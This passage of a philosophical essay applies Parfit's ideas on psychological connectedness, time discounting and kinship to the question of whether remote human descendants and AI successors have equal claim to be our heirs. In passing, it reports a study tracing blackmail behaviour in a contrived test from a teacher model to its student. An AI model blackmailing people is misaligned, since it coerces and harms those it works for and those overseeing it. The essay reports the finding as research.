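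Steering can leave room for moral progress that we would endorse on reflection, and Carlsmith wants it to. He also thinks it differs from brainwashing. If someone diverts a rolling boulder from a button that would create Sally, a paperclipper, to one that creates the more principled Bill, they haven't altered Sally's mind. He still feels uneasy about controlling what future people value, and he thinks the same unease should apply to controlling AI.

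The two lines could therefore end up level because both drift, or because people steer both. Step 2 would be true in either case, so it gives no reason to let them drift. The Aristotle example also shows a weakness in measuring connectedness with a half-life. A conviction that later people give up for good reasons lowers the total as much as one they forget.

### Which line would fade faster

One reason to expect AI values to drift further than human values is that human biology evolves slowly. Any human culture, however strange, has to suit creatures who get hungry, grow up slowly and depend on each other. But developers can redesign an AI system completely within a few years, and competition might favour designs that care about nothing we care about.

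But biology mostly preserves traits that all humans share, which are not distinctive. So it gives us more reason to expect remote humans to resemble us than to be psychologically connected to us. Biology may not guarantee even a resemblance if people start to redesign their own bodies and brains.

Anyone with a model's file can copy it exactly, an advantage no human line has. A model from 2026 could in principle still be running in the year 1,000,000, and with error correction it could keep every link to us that it has now. If such a model were in charge by then, it would be far more connected to us than any human then alive.

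Developers keep replacing their models. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, had to leave Gemini 3 Pro out of part of his analysis because Google no longer offered the model, which dated only from late 2025. Someone may well have kept the file, but a stored model has no place in the world. To be our successor, it would have to keep its place against newer and more capable systems for a million years, or some institution would have to keep it there.

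Frequent replacement could make the AI line fade very quickly. Suppose each new generation in both lines keeps 99 per cent of the previous one's links. If a human generation takes 25 years and a new AI model arrives every six months, the human line would lose half its links in about 1,700 years and the AI line in about 34. To fade at the same rate as the human line, the AI line could lose only about 0.02 per cent of its links with each new model.

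There is some evidence that models change from one release to the next. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) gave the same tests of trustworthiness to three successive generations of four open-source model families. Scores differed between neighbouring generations by well over the amount expected if nothing had changed. Zhang and colleagues likewise found different value profiles in successive releases from the same family. Neither result gives a half-life, partly because new models are also trained directly on human writing and can recover links that an earlier model lost.

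Models also inherit traits from each other. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) examines what a new model picks up when it is trained on the answers of an older "teacher" model. It traces two of the new model's traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a contrived test, largely to the teacher. Dropping some small sets of prompts from the training data did not remove these traits, but having a different teacher answer those prompts did. Engels and Nanda think good behaviour could be passed down in the same way once a teacher has it. An AI line could then preserve its earlier traits quite faithfully, including quirks that no human chose.

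Stroganov's main experiment provides the most encouraging evidence of stability. He let six models write and repeatedly revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tested drafts in conversations and could stop when it predicted that further changes would not help. Over 54 runs, all six models repeatedly wrote honesty, clarity and curiosity into their prompts. These values remained even in a GPT-4o run with more than 100 revisions, although their wording kept changing.

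Stroganov analysed the wording of the prompts, not the models' behaviour. The model also stayed the same throughout each run, so the same values may have returned because the same model kept writing them in. In this respect, each run was closer to one person rewriting a diary a hundred times than to a hundred generations of a family.

### Absolute gaps and ratios

None of this evidence establishes how fast connectedness fades in either line, but an invented example shows what happens if it fades faster for AIs. Suppose a connectedness of 1 means passing on everything distinctive about us. Humans start at 0.9 with a half-life of 500 years, and AIs start at 0.5 with a half-life of 100 years. Neither line has any permanent links. After t years, connectedness is 0.9 × 2^(−t/500) for humans and 0.5 × 2^(−t/100) for AIs.

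| Years from now | Humans | AIs | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 1.8 |
| 50 | 0.84 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 2.4 |
| 200 | 0.68 | 0.13 | 0.56 | 5.5 |
| 1,000 | 0.225 | 0.0005 | 0.224 | 460 |
| 5,000 | 0.0009 | 4 × 10^-16 | 0.0009 | about 2 trillion |

The gap in connectedness between the two lines grows for almost two centuries because the AIs lose their links faster. It then shrinks as the humans lose theirs too, and after 5,000 years it has almost vanished. The ratio of human to AI connectedness, however, keeps growing forever. So a defender of step 2 could point to the gap, and a critic could point to the ratio.

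The argument depends on the absolute difference in connectedness, not the ratio. If complete connectedness to us entitled an heir to £1,000, and anything less to a proportional share, then after 5,000 years the human would receive 88 pence and the AI effectively nothing. The human's share would be about two trillion times as large, but a difference of 88 pence is a poor reason to recognise the human as an heir and exclude the AI.

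The ratio would matter to someone who thought connectedness was the only basis for concern. Under the formula in *Eigenism*, for instance, one human in this example would count as much as two trillion equally happy AIs. Step 2 can treat the difference as negligible only if we have other reasons to care about both.

Step 2 also requires the gap to close, and it might not. If a tenth of the humans' original links were permanent and none of the AIs' were, the gap would settle at 0.09 and step 2 would fail. That could happen if human institutions preserved a creed while commercial competition shaped AI. If the AIs kept permanent links and the humans did not, step 2 would hold easily.

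Even when the gap does close, the AIs lose their connectedness to us much sooner than the humans do. If "almost no connectedness" means less than 0.01 on this scale, the AIs reach that point after about 560 years and the humans after about 3,250. For the roughly 2,700 years in between, a critic could fairly object that only the humans are still connected to us.

The levelling argument doesn't apply to the near future, which is when any handover to AI would happen. After 50 years the gap in connectedness in the example is 0.49, so anyone who values connectedness has a substantial reason to prefer the human line, apart from any harm to people alive at the time. Choosing a line also means choosing every stage of it. Summed over the years, connectedness comes to about 650 for the human line and about 72 for the AI line, and nearly all of that difference builds up in the first 3,000 years. Someone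 could accept that the two lines will be level in the year 1,000,000 and still oppose a handover in 2076 because of the connectedness that would be lost in the centuries after it.

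## Deciding whether concern should follow connectedness

Someone who learns that a person will be in great pain next year has a reason to prevent it if they can. If they then learn that the pain will be their own, most of us would say they have an additional reason. Parfit asked what this additional reason is based on. He called the attitude it supports special concern, and connectedness is one of the things that might justify it.

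The original reason for concern does not depend on connectedness. We owe some weight to any being whose interests count morally, including a complete stranger, and this **baseline concern** stays the same however few links there are. The pain of someone who will have forgotten everything by tomorrow is as bad as anyone else's. When Parfit asks whether concern should follow connectedness, he means how much more our future selves should matter to us than a stranger does, not how much a person matters.

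### Whether special concern is justified at all

Parfit was a reductionist about persons. He thought that a person's survival just consists in physical and psychological links over time, with no deep further fact, such as a soul. Some philosophers think this would leave us with no reason for special concern for our own futures, a view Parfit called the Extreme Claim. Richard Swinburne, who rejects reductionism, holds that continuity of this kind has no value in itself. John Perry, who accepts reductionism, thinks he has no more reason to prevent his own future pain than a stranger's, unless the pain would interfere with his present projects. According to the Moderate Claim, the psychological links do give us a reason for special concern. Parfit thought both claims were defensible and found no argument that refuted either.

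Parfit rejected one argument that appeals to love. We seem to have reasons to care specially about our children, and those reasons don't come from a deep further fact, so perhaps the links within a life can provide reasons too. A defender of the Extreme Claim can reply that this only moves the problem, because we still need a reason to care now about what will happen later to the people we love. Answering that we will still love them then assumes that we should already care about what we will care about later. Parfit thought this reply had some force. He also noticed that a parent may be more distressed by a child's coming pain than by their own, but does not anticipate feeling the child's pain.

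The fact that nearly everyone has special concern for their own future doesn't help show that this concern is justified. Animals without such concern would have been more likely to die before reproducing, so we would have it whether or not it was justified.

If the Extreme Claim is true, step 3 of the levelling argument is easy to defend. Weak connectedness could not disqualify remote descendants, because even strong connectedness would give us no reason to favour anyone. Remote descendants and AI successors would both be owed baseline concern, if their interests count at all. Fading connectedness weakens our reason to favour descendants only if the Moderate Claim is true.

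### Caring less about a distant self

Suppose you will have a day of pain tomorrow and another in forty years. You have far more psychological links to yourself tomorrow than to yourself in forty years. Parfit's claim (C) is that you may therefore rationally care less about the later pain. This is a discount rate based on the weakening of the links, not on time itself. It hardly applies to the near future, since you are linked to yourself next month nearly as closely as to yourself tomorrow.

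Even if claim (C) is true, saving for old age is no less in your interest. Self-interest covers a whole life equally, as Parfit pointed out in his reply to Lewis, so weak psychological connections can't change what is in your interest, only how much weight it is rational to give self-interest. Someone might care less about their old age because few of their present hopes, loves and ideals will survive until then.

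Parfit first defended (C) with the general principle that it is not irrational to believe an important relation matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. The philosopher Shelly Kagan objected that this begs the question, and Parfit withdrew the argument. Even if every marble taken from a jar so far has been white, we can't argue that the last one must be white because all the marbles are. Likewise, connectedness might be an exception to the general principle.

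According to claim (E), a very great loss of connectedness could justify less concern, but no ordinary life contains so great a loss, and smaller losses should make no difference. Parfit replied that many relations, including friendship, indebtedness and responsibility, can rationally seem less important when they are weaker. He also thought (E) was indefensible, because connectedness is one of our two grounds for special concern, and it can't be irrational to care less when one of those grounds is weaker.

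This reply may not persuade someone who thinks a weaker ground can still support full concern. But the dispute matters less for remote descendants than for old age, because a million years would bring the kind of loss that, under (E), is a reason for caring less.

Under claim (C), our concern may fade as connectedness weakens, but it doesn't have to. According to Parfit, a person makes no mistake by caring equally about every part of their future, or by caring less as the connections weaken, provided their concern doesn't fade too steeply. A critic needs more than this permission to reject step 3. Even if we may care less about remote descendants, it doesn't follow that we should, or that they have no claim to be our heirs.

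### Connectedness, continuity or both

Parfit believed that connectedness and continuity both matter, and he knew of no argument that one matters more. But he did argue against the view that only continuity matters. If two days from now your only memories of experiences were of tomorrow's, the chain of memories would be unbroken, but you would have lost every memory of your life so far. Most people would deeply regret that loss. You could also stop loving everyone you now love, or replace all your aims, without any break in continuity.

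These examples appeal to what people want from their own lives, including some unity. It is less obvious that we want such unity from history. People who would be horrified to lose their own memories are rarely troubled that nobody remembers the Stone Age. Someone could accept Parfit's argument about a single life and still think that continuity is enough between generations.

According to *Is connectedess necessary to what matters in survival?*, the standard psychological theory holds that a future person can have what matters in your survival without being connected to you by any direct psychological link. Lewis disagreed and made connectedness necessary, as his Methuselah case showed. His view also implies that one body may contain several people at once, since overlapping stretches of a very long life would each count as a person. He tried to soften this by counting the momentary stages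 of people instead of the people themselves. The article argues that this fails and that his view leads to further absurdities.

Lewis required psychological connectedness for survival. If we also required it of our heirs, neither remote human descendants nor AI successors would qualify, so a critic who wants to exclude only AI successors cannot use this requirement.

If only continuity matters, fading connectedness is irrelevant, and our concern should depend on whether an unbroken chain links us to our remote descendants and to AI successors. On Parfit's strict definition, the human line would break at every birth, because a newborn has almost none of its parents' memories or intentions. On the looser standard, the line could be continuous as long as each generation takes on enough from the one before.

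A line of AI successors might also be continuous by the looser standard, since models can learn from both human writing and earlier models. But it is uncertain whether enough of our aims would be passed on with the knowledge, and whether some redesign would break that continuity.

Parfit holds that psychological connectedness and continuity both matter. On this view, fading connectedness removes one reason to prefer human descendants, but continuity may still provide another. If the human line is continuous with us and the AI line is not, that reason does not weaken over time. If both lines are continuous with us, continuity gives no reason to prefer the human one.

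Continuity may give only a weak reason for special concern. It can hold across any number of steps because it ignores how much has changed between the two ends. Parfit made a similar point about being a relative. If being a relative has no degrees, the birds outside his window were as much his relatives as his children were, since they all shared ancestors. Yet if he left his money to his relatives and gave his children the largest shares, neither his cousins nor the birds could reasonably claim equal shares on the ground that they were equally related to him. Similarly, we may have continuity, in a sense without degrees, with people a million years from now, and that may still support little special concern for them.

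A stricter account of continuity would put remote human descendants and AI successors on a par again. In *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?* (2021), Gustafsson examines the view that you are justified in having special concern for a future person if and only if that person will be psychologically continuous with you. He argues that no purely psychological version of this view succeeds.

In one of his cases, a sleeping pill erases all memory of the half-hour before sleep. If only memories count, and the chain of memories has to run forwards in time, then during that half-hour you have no reason for special concern about whoever wakes up in your bed, which is hard to believe. We could avoid this by letting the chain run back to before the forgotten half-hour and then forwards to the morning. But if surgeons divided someone's brain between two bodies, a chain like this would also connect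 the two resulting people through their shared past, and neither seems justified in special concern for the other.

We could instead keep the forward direction and count lasting beliefs and desires as well as memories. Gustafsson then imagines that one of the two people publishes a philosophy paper that leads the other to share many of its author's most fundamental beliefs. He finds such links too trivial to justify special concern, however many there are. He argues that the remedy is to count only links that run through a continuing brain, which makes the account no longer purely psychological.

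Remote descendants would get our beliefs much as the reader got the paper's, and language models get them the same way. No continuing brain connects us to either. If Gustafsson is right, psychology gives us no reason for special concern about either, and a critic who prefers human heirs will need another reason, such as biological descent.

### Preferring a less connected successor

Even where connectedness matters, more of it is not always better. Parfit thought it too crude to say that a relation with half the usual connectedness is half as good as ordinary survival. He thought the value to him of his relation to a later person depended both on how connected they were and on how much he valued that person's features.

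Parfit imagined hypnosis that would rid him of his untidiness, laziness, fear of flying, nicotine addiction and all his memories of a wretched life. He would then have much less connectedness to the person who woke up, but the loss of bad features would more than make up for it. A different change could be nearly as bad as death. Parfit suggested that someone whose life has meaning only because of the struggle for socialism and the music of Wagner would become a tone-deaf floating voter after merging with a conservative who hates Wagner.

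The same two factors could lead us to prefer the less connected of two heirs. Suppose that one human line has preserved our century's feuds and prejudices for a million years, while an AI line has lost them along with nearly everything else. The humans would have more distinctive links to us, but many of us would wish those links had been lost. The formula in *Eigenism* makes no separate allowance for whether we value those links. Parfit's second factor doesn't favor AI successors in general, because an AI line could also have features that we find worthless, and people with different ideals will disagree about which features those are.

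### Ahmed's objection

Letting concern follow connectedness may be a mistake even within one life. Ahmed (2018) argues in *Rationality and Future Discounting* that someone whose concern follows connectedness will accept trades that leave them worse off on some days and better off on none.

His example concerns Alice, who expects 60 units of wellbeing on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday she values a unit on Thursday at 0.8 of a unit on Wednesday. Someone offers her 30 more units on Thursday in exchange for 20 on Wednesday. The 30 units are worth 24 Wednesday units to her, so she accepts. By Tuesday, Wednesday is only a day away, and she values a Thursday unit at 0.2 of a Wednesday unit. Now 40 Thursday units are worth 8 Wednesday units to her, so she gives them up for 10 on Wednesday.

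| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade | 40 | 90 |
| After Tuesday's trade | 50 | 50 |

Alice has lost ten units on each day through trades she welcomed. She loses because the same one-day wait matters more to her when it is close than when it is further away. Discounting alone does not cause these losses.

Ahmed argues that connectedness produces this pattern because some links last longer than others. Suppose that Alice's links are half memories and half character traits, and that each day she loses half of her remaining memories and a fifth of her remaining traits. Her connectedness to herself is 0.65 after one day, 0.445 after two and about 0.32 after three. From the first day to the second, it falls to 68 per cent of its previous level, but from the second to the third it falls only to 72 per cent. The loss slows because the more durable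 traits make up a growing share of the links that are left.

With these rates, the exploitation is much milder. Suppose Alice again starts with 60 units on each day. On Monday, she would trade 14.2 of Wednesday's units for 20 more on Thursday. On Tuesday, she would trade 20.5 of Thursday's units for 14.1 more on Wednesday. She would end with 59.9 units on Wednesday and 59.5 on Thursday.

Giving weight to continuity as well does not solve the problem. Within Alice's life, continuity behaves like one more link that never fades, so it adds to the mixture of rates. Ahmed also considers weighting each future benefit by Alice's confidence that continuity will last until then. This can avoid the exploitation, but it gives her no reason to discount a future she is certain to reach, and (C) was supposed to justify that discounting.

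One of the argument's two assumptions is that Alice is equally patient at all times, so that on Tuesday she treats Wednesday just as she treated Tuesday on Monday. If she grew more patient at the right rate, nobody could exploit her. Ahmed replies that neither her age alone nor Parfit's two relations give her a reason to become more patient.

The other assumption is that each link has a constant chance of breaking. Alice may not know these chances, but Ahmed thinks she only needs to know that some kinds of link outlast others. The difficulty would disappear if all links broke at the same rate, but most people's traits last longer than their memories of breakfast.

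If Ahmed is right, (C) permits a self-defeating kind of concern, and Parfit was too quick to say that such concern could not be irrational. A critic of step 3 would then lose the best model for letting concern fade with connectedness. Ahmed extends the objection to other mixtures of links, such as family lines with different chances of dying out, but it is weaker between generations. Alice makes both trades and bears both losses herself. If one generation makes a bargain and the next undoes it, they have a conflict of interest, but neither has necessarily acted against its own aims.

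### How people treat their future selves

People's choices suggest that concern often follows connectedness, whether or not it should. In *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* (2010), Bartels and Rips report five studies of students at two American universities. In the first two, participants rated how connected they expected to be to their future selves at various dates up to 40 years ahead, and made choices about their own future. In the other three, they chose on behalf of fictional 20-year-olds who would go through a large change, such as a religious conversion, in 10, 20 or 30 years.

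| Study | Participants analysed | What they decided | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | What later sum of money would match an earlier one | Median correlation of −0.65 between loss of connectedness over a period and patience over it |
| 2 | 28 | The same for money and for good days at work | Median correlations from −0.36 to −0.45 |
| 3 | 36 | Whether a character should take a smaller payment or wait for a larger one | Patience of 2.86 over periods with a large change and 3.18 over others, on a scale from 1 to 4 |
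| 4 | 52 | The same, with events chosen not to affect the need for money | 2.96 and 3.11 |
| 5a | 42 | How to divide 20 extra days off between two years | 2.53 and 2.74, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| 5b | 36 | How to divide 20 extra working days between two years | 2.63 and 2.52, not statistically significant |

The correlations were calculated separately for each participant, so they show that people tended to be less patient over the periods in which they expected to change most, but not that people who feel more connected to their future selves are more patient than others. An earlier study by Shane Frederick looked for that link between connectedness and patience across people and found almost nothing, and Bartels and Rips found little when they analysed their own data the same way. They point out that in the first study anything that changes quickly at first and slowly later would probably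 have correlated with patience.

The fictional characters help with this problem because their large changes came at different dates. In the third study, participants thought connectedness fell by about 35 points out of 100 over a period with a large change and about eight over other periods. A character might have to choose, for example, between $1,650 in five years and $4,740 in fifteen. Participants were more likely to take the early money if a large change would come between the two dates.

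A war zone or a kidnapping might also make a payment less certain or less useful. So for the fourth study, Bartels and Rips chose large changes that a separate group of 23 people had judged unlikely to affect the payment or the desire for it. One character discovered that he was adopted, and another was buried by an avalanche but rescued unharmed. The effect remained but was smaller, with a partial eta squared (a standard measure of effect size that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.17, compared with 0.27 in the third study. It was 0.16 for days off and only 0.05 for working days.

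The result for working days may be weak because participants wanted both to get a burden over with and to leave it to a more distant self. They generally scheduled the extra work early, but slightly less so when a large change was coming. The contrast between days off and working days was statistically significant, although the result for working days alone was not.

These studies provide some evidence that expecting to change makes people less willing to wait for benefits. They provide little evidence about what happens when connectedness almost disappears, because even after a large change and 35 years, participants in the third study still gave the characters between 32 and 38 points out of 100. Other explanations are also possible. For example, people may feel less certain about what a much-changed person will be like, and Bartels and Rips did not design the studies to rule this out.

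The studies also don't show whether people have good reasons for their choices. Parfit's point about evolution applies here too, since an attitude can be common without being justified. Ahmed's objection may even apply to the participants, who, like Alice, minded a delay more when it was close. In a follow-up study with equal seven-year periods, a sum of money kept about 84 per cent of its value to them for each year of delay in the first period, but between 91 and 93 per cent in the later ones.

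### From one life to generations

Claim (C) compares one person at two times, so it does not yet apply to remote descendants or AI successors. To use it against either, a critic must first show that the relevant relation holds between different people. Parfit said that, as things are, it does not, which is why we are more closely related to ourselves even in distant old age than to anyone else. Generations are related under the looser standard, but the critic still has to explain why a belief passed on by teaching should justify the same sort of concern as a memory. Gustafsson's published paper gives a reason to doubt that it does.

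The critic also has to say what the concern is for. While discussing his own imagined division, Parfit considered someone who would not be him but could finish his unfinished book. If he cared about this person only as someone who could act on his behalf, the person's pain would give him no special reason for concern unless it interfered with the book. Some of our hopes for heirs are similar, as when we want somebody to look after the cathedrals and carry on the research. If that is all we want, psychological connections matter only as far as they help with the work, and a capable AI successor might do it as well as a human.

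A further difficulty is whose links should count. Under claim (C), each person's concern may follow that person's own links, but a generation has no single set of memories and aims. If one founder's creed lasted for a million years and everyone else's beliefs vanished, the founder might have grounds for special concern that the others lacked. Averaging their links would describe the generation as a whole, but it wouldn't determine how much any one member should care.

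The critic needs a reason to think that weak links reduce what we owe to later beings, but Parfit's own comparison suggests the opposite. He imagined a boy who starts to smoke, hardly caring that he may suffer greatly for it fifty years later. Parfit thought we can't call all such acts irrational, but he held that this one is morally wrong because the boy risks inflicting a painful early death on someone who cannot object. He compared the boy's future self to future generations, who have no vote and whose interests need protection. As the boy's links to the older man weaken, the ordinary rules for treating other people apply more strongly.

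## Setting the argument beside Parfit's case against time discounting

Parfit allowed people to care less about their own distant futures, but he thought no government should give a death less weight because it will happen later. These views seem to conflict, because if concern may fade as a relation weakens, and relations weaken over time, then we should care very little about anyone living a million years from now. Step 3 is the claim that remote descendants can still be our heirs when almost all the links have gone, so it depends on how the two views fit together.

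Pure time discounting would not help a critic who wants to exclude only AI successors. A human and an AI that both live in the year 1,000,000 are equally far away in time, so the same discount would apply to both, and it would make both count for practically nothing. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, a paper on how much we should care about the far future, considers a rate of only 0.01 per cent a year. At that rate, our interests would be more than 10^43 times as important as those of people a million years from now.

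### Why lateness does not matter in itself

In the early 1980s, some people proposed discounting future deaths from nuclear waste. Their proposal relied on a social discount rate, which reduces the importance of every cost and benefit by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. Parfit attacked the use of such a rate in *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983). He objected to discounting the deaths and injuries themselves, but not to adjusting sums of money for inflation.

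Some of Parfit's figures are too high for the discount rates he gives. He wrote that at 5 per cent a year, one death next year counts for more than a billion deaths in 400 years. The factor is about 300 million, and it takes about 425 years to reach a billion. He also wrote that at 10 per cent, a delay of twenty years reduces an effect's importance by a factor of more than ten, but the correct factor is about 6.7. These errors do not weaken his objection, since it is no easier to believe that one death next year matters as much as 300 million deaths in 400 years.

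Parfit's explanation for the appeal of discounting was that later effects tend to differ from earlier ones in other ways that do matter. He thought we should judge each of these differences separately. He considered six arguments for a social discount rate and answered five of them roughly as follows:

- If most voters care less about the far future, a democratic government perhaps should too, but a majority's lack of concern can't show that the lack of concern is justified.
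- Predictions about the far future are often less reliable, which is a reason to discount for improbability but not to give less weight to a death that does occur.
- People can reinvest a benefit that they receive early, but they can't reinvest their enjoyment of a beautiful stretch of countryside.
- Our successors may be richer than we are and so lose less from a given cost, but then the reason for discounting is their wealth, and some of them may be poor.
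- Without a discount rate, small benefits that last for ever might demand enormous sacrifices from us, but we can limit those sacrifices directly without treating a major catastrophe as less important than a minor one that happens sooner.

He also compared time with space. Most of our relatives and fellow citizens live closer to us than foreigners do, yet nobody proposes to care less about people by some percentage per yard. Riedener asks us to imagine that the whole universe will freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing. You would still have just as much reason to buy a present for your partner's birthday tomorrow.

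Parfit's method also applies to the comparison between humans and AIs. A critic might argue that AI successors are less likely to exist in the year 1,000,000, or that they will be so rich that nothing we leave them will matter. Either point could be a good reason to do less for them now. But the critic would have to show that it applies more to AIs than to humans, and neither point is about fading memories.

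### Kinship and the weight we owe to strangers

Parfit's sixth argument, from special relations, is the most relevant to the levelling argument. Most of us believe that we should give some weight to strangers' interests but may, or should, give priority to certain people, such as our children, parents, pupils and patients. Our immediate successors will be our own children, so we give their welfare extra weight, and we may give our grandchildren's welfare some extra weight too, though less. Similarly, a government that puts its own citizens first might favour their future children and, to a lesser degree, their grandchildren.

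**Discounting for kinship** means giving later generations less extra weight because they are less closely related to us. Kinship correlates with time more reliably than wealth or probability does, since our grandchildren can't all be born before our children. Parfit recognized that people might therefore use an ordinary discount rate to represent kinship, and he gave two reasons not to.

First, an ordinary discount rate reduces the weight of later people without limit, whereas a discount for kinship should level off. Perhaps effects on our children should concern us more than effects on our grandchildren, but it is much harder to believe that the fifteenth generation should concern us more than the sixteenth. A year later, in *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit explained that we ought to give some weight to strangers, and at least as much to our own descendants.

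His other reason was that the discount should not apply to grave harms. Suppose the US government predicts that fallout from a nuclear test will kill several people. The government may generally give priority to its own citizens, but Parfit thought this would not justify moving the test to the Indian Ocean so that foreigners die instead. He took the same view of grave harms to our remote successors.

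A simple formula shows how a discount can level off. Let w(g) be the weight we give to someone g generations after us:

w(g) = 1 + 9 × 0.5^g

The 1 is baseline concern, the weight we owe to a complete stranger. The rest is extra weight for kinship, which starts at 9 for ourselves and halves with each generation. These numbers are illustrative. The table compares the result with an ordinary discount of 1.5 per cent a year. Both start at a weight of 10, and each generation is taken to be 25 years.

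| Generation | Years from now | Kinship discount with a floor | Ordinary discount of 1.5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 25 | 5.5 | 6.9 |
| 5 | 125 | 1.28 | 1.56 |
| 10 | 250 | 1.009 | 0.24 |
| 20 | 500 | 1.00001 | 0.006 |
| 40,000 | 1,000,000 | 1 | about 10^-6465 |

For the first few generations, the ordinary discount gives our descendants more weight than the kinship discount does. But after about 155 years it gives them less weight than a living stranger gets, and their weight keeps shrinking. Under the kinship discount, remote descendants lose all their extra weight but keep baseline concern.

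Descendants who live further in the future are usually more distant kin, but not always. If a clinic stored a couple's embryo for 500 years, the resulting child would still be only one generation away from them. The kinship discount would give that child a weight of 5.5, while the ordinary discount would give 0.006.

Parfit's two views are therefore compatible. In rejecting time discounting, he denies that a later date makes anyone's interests less important. The special concern he allows to weaken is the extra weight we give to people because of their relation to us, and it can fall to zero without affecting the baseline weight of their interests.

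The same applies if the extra weight depends on psychological connectedness instead of kinship. Riedener considers extending Parfit's idea about a single life to humanity as a whole, and notes that even your most distant future self would presumably be at least as closely connected to you as a stranger is. Suppose we replace 0.5^g in the formula with connectedness on a scale from 0 to 1. In the earlier invented example, human connectedness after 5,000 years was about two trillion times AI connectedness, but the weights would be about 1.008 for the human and 1 for an AI whose interests count. After only 50 years, the weights would be about 8.6 and 4.2, so there would still be considerable support for preferring the human line.

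Baseline concern is not enough to make someone an heir, though. We owe it to living strangers without expecting or hoping that they will inherit anything from us. A critic of step 3 could therefore accept Parfit's baseline but insist that an heir must also have some of the extra weight. By the year 1,000,000, however, neither human descendants nor AI successors would have any of that extra weight, so this requirement would exclude both.

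### Mogensen's defence of discounting for kinship

The philosopher Andreas Mogensen thinks kinship deserves more attention than Parfit gave it. His paper *'The only ethical argument for positive δ'?* (2019) takes up a suggestion by Nicholas Stern, an economist who sets δ (delta), the rate of pure time preference, close to zero. Stern described partiality towards nearer generations as the only ethical argument for a positive rate that had some traction. Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people have a lower moral status. Likewise, we could favour nearer generations without thinking that later people matter less in themselves.

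Mogensen rejects Parfit's claim that special relations make no difference to grave harms. If a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, many people think you may divert it to a side track where it will kill one. But your reasons against diverting it seem much stronger if that one person is your own child.

This example differs from the nuclear test because a parent who refuses to divert the trolley lets five strangers die, whereas a government that moves the test causes the deaths of foreigners to spare its own citizens. Someone could accept that parents have especially strong reasons not to kill their children and still deny that they may redirect a deadly threat from their child to a stranger.

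He also argues that grave harms to future people are harder to identify than they seem. Climate policy, for example, affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, perhaps nobody alive would have existed under a different policy, and on some accounts a policy can't harm people who would otherwise never have existed. Mogensen accepts that their suffering still matters. The same difficulty would arise for AI successors, because our choices largely determine which AI systems exist.

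Mogensen agrees with Parfit that the discount rate must eventually fall to zero or approach it. Economists usually avoid a falling rate because people who use one may later want to reverse their plans even though they have learned nothing new, as Ahmed's Alice did. Mogensen replies that consistency over time is a reasonable demand on one person but not on a society, because its later members are different people with different loyalties, and two people can disagree without either being inconsistent.

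Mogensen then tests how steep a discount can be, given the floor that our descendants should never count for less than living strangers. At a discount rate of 1.5 per cent a year, one of us would count for as much as 1,710 people living 500 years from now. Given the floor, we would also have to value one of us above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen thinks would take "an excessive degree of clan loyalty".

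He suggests that the weight of distant descendants should never fall below 1/500 of our own. If we allow for that much partiality by replacing the 9 in the formula with 499, the twentieth generation has a weight of about 1.0005, and the 40,000th still has a weight of 1. How strongly we favour our close relatives therefore makes no practical difference to the weight of remote descendants.

Most of this partiality is also optional. A parent may buy an expensive present for their child instead of buying a cheap one and giving the difference to children in extreme poverty. In effect, the parent gives their child's welfare hundreds or thousands of times as much weight as a stranger's. Mogensen thinks morality permits this but requires much less partiality. A critic who says that we must prefer human heirs on grounds of kinship can rely only on the smaller amount that morality requires.

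### Whether kinship favours humans over AIs at any distance

Discounting for kinship seems ill-suited to global decisions, because they also affect other people's descendants. Someone in a rich country may have to choose between helping poor people abroad now and protecting those people's descendants from climate change. If the person choosing is related to neither group, kinship gives no reason to favour the people who are closer in time.

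Mogensen's solution is to consider what humanity has reason to do collectively. Suppose that Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter and a stranger called Zoya are drowning. Hiroko and Nadezhda can rescue any two of them, but only by working together. Individually, neither parent has reason to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and Zoya. Together, though, they have most reason to save the two children. In the same way, humanity as a whole may have reasons to favour the next generation over later ones. From this collective point of view, no future human is a stranger, because every future human will descend from people alive now.

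A critic of the levelling argument might use this to argue that humans have a permanent advantage. All future humans would be humanity's relatives and AI successors would be strangers, whether they lived in 2100 or in the year 1,000,000.

But being a relative does not guarantee extra weight. In Mogensen's view, humanity's partiality declines from one generation to the next, and after 40,000 generations none is left for the humans. Following a suggestion from the philosopher Alex Dietz, he also points out that it is only an accident that humanity has no living strangers. We might have discovered other humans on distant planets, and we would have owed them baseline concern. Since this accident should not affect how we treat our descendants, the comparison with strangers still limits how steep the discount can be.

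The critic could give every human descendant a permanent bonus. With a bonus of 0.5, a remote human would have a weight of 1.5, against 1 for an AI whose interests count. The levelling argument does not rule this out. But a permanent bonus cannot come from a relation that fades with each generation, so it would need a separate defence, perhaps one based on loyalty to our species.

Mogensen's account doesn't settle whether AIs could be kin either. He uses the word for whatever relationships give family members reasons to favour one another, and he leaves open how much biology matters. Adoption shows that upbringing can matter a great deal, and Hanson calls AIs our "mind children". If AIs did count as kin, their extra weight would fade too. If a new model appeared every six months, an AI line would go through two million generations in a million years, compared with 40,000 for humans. Both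 lines would have lost practically all their extra weight long before then.

For remote successors, the more important question is who is owed baseline concern. Mogensen's paper describes it as the concern we owe to all people. But Mogensen's 2019 talk on the same idea, *The Only Ethical Argument for Positive Delta?*, describes kinship as a "top up" to the concern we owe to any sentient being. On this wider description, a sentient AI successor would be owed the same baseline concern as a human.

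The collective point of view is open to question. Mogensen acknowledges that parents' reasons don't automatically pass to the groups they belong to, since humanity is not Kasei's parent even if Hiroko is. Riedener wonders whether it makes sense to speak of whole generations as related to each other.

Concern for descendants may also make little difference to policy. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, models a society in which people's utility depends partly on their descendants' consumption. If the society gives enough weight to the utility of future generations, people's concern for their own descendants has almost no effect on which policies are best.

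### Lloyd's defence of time discounting

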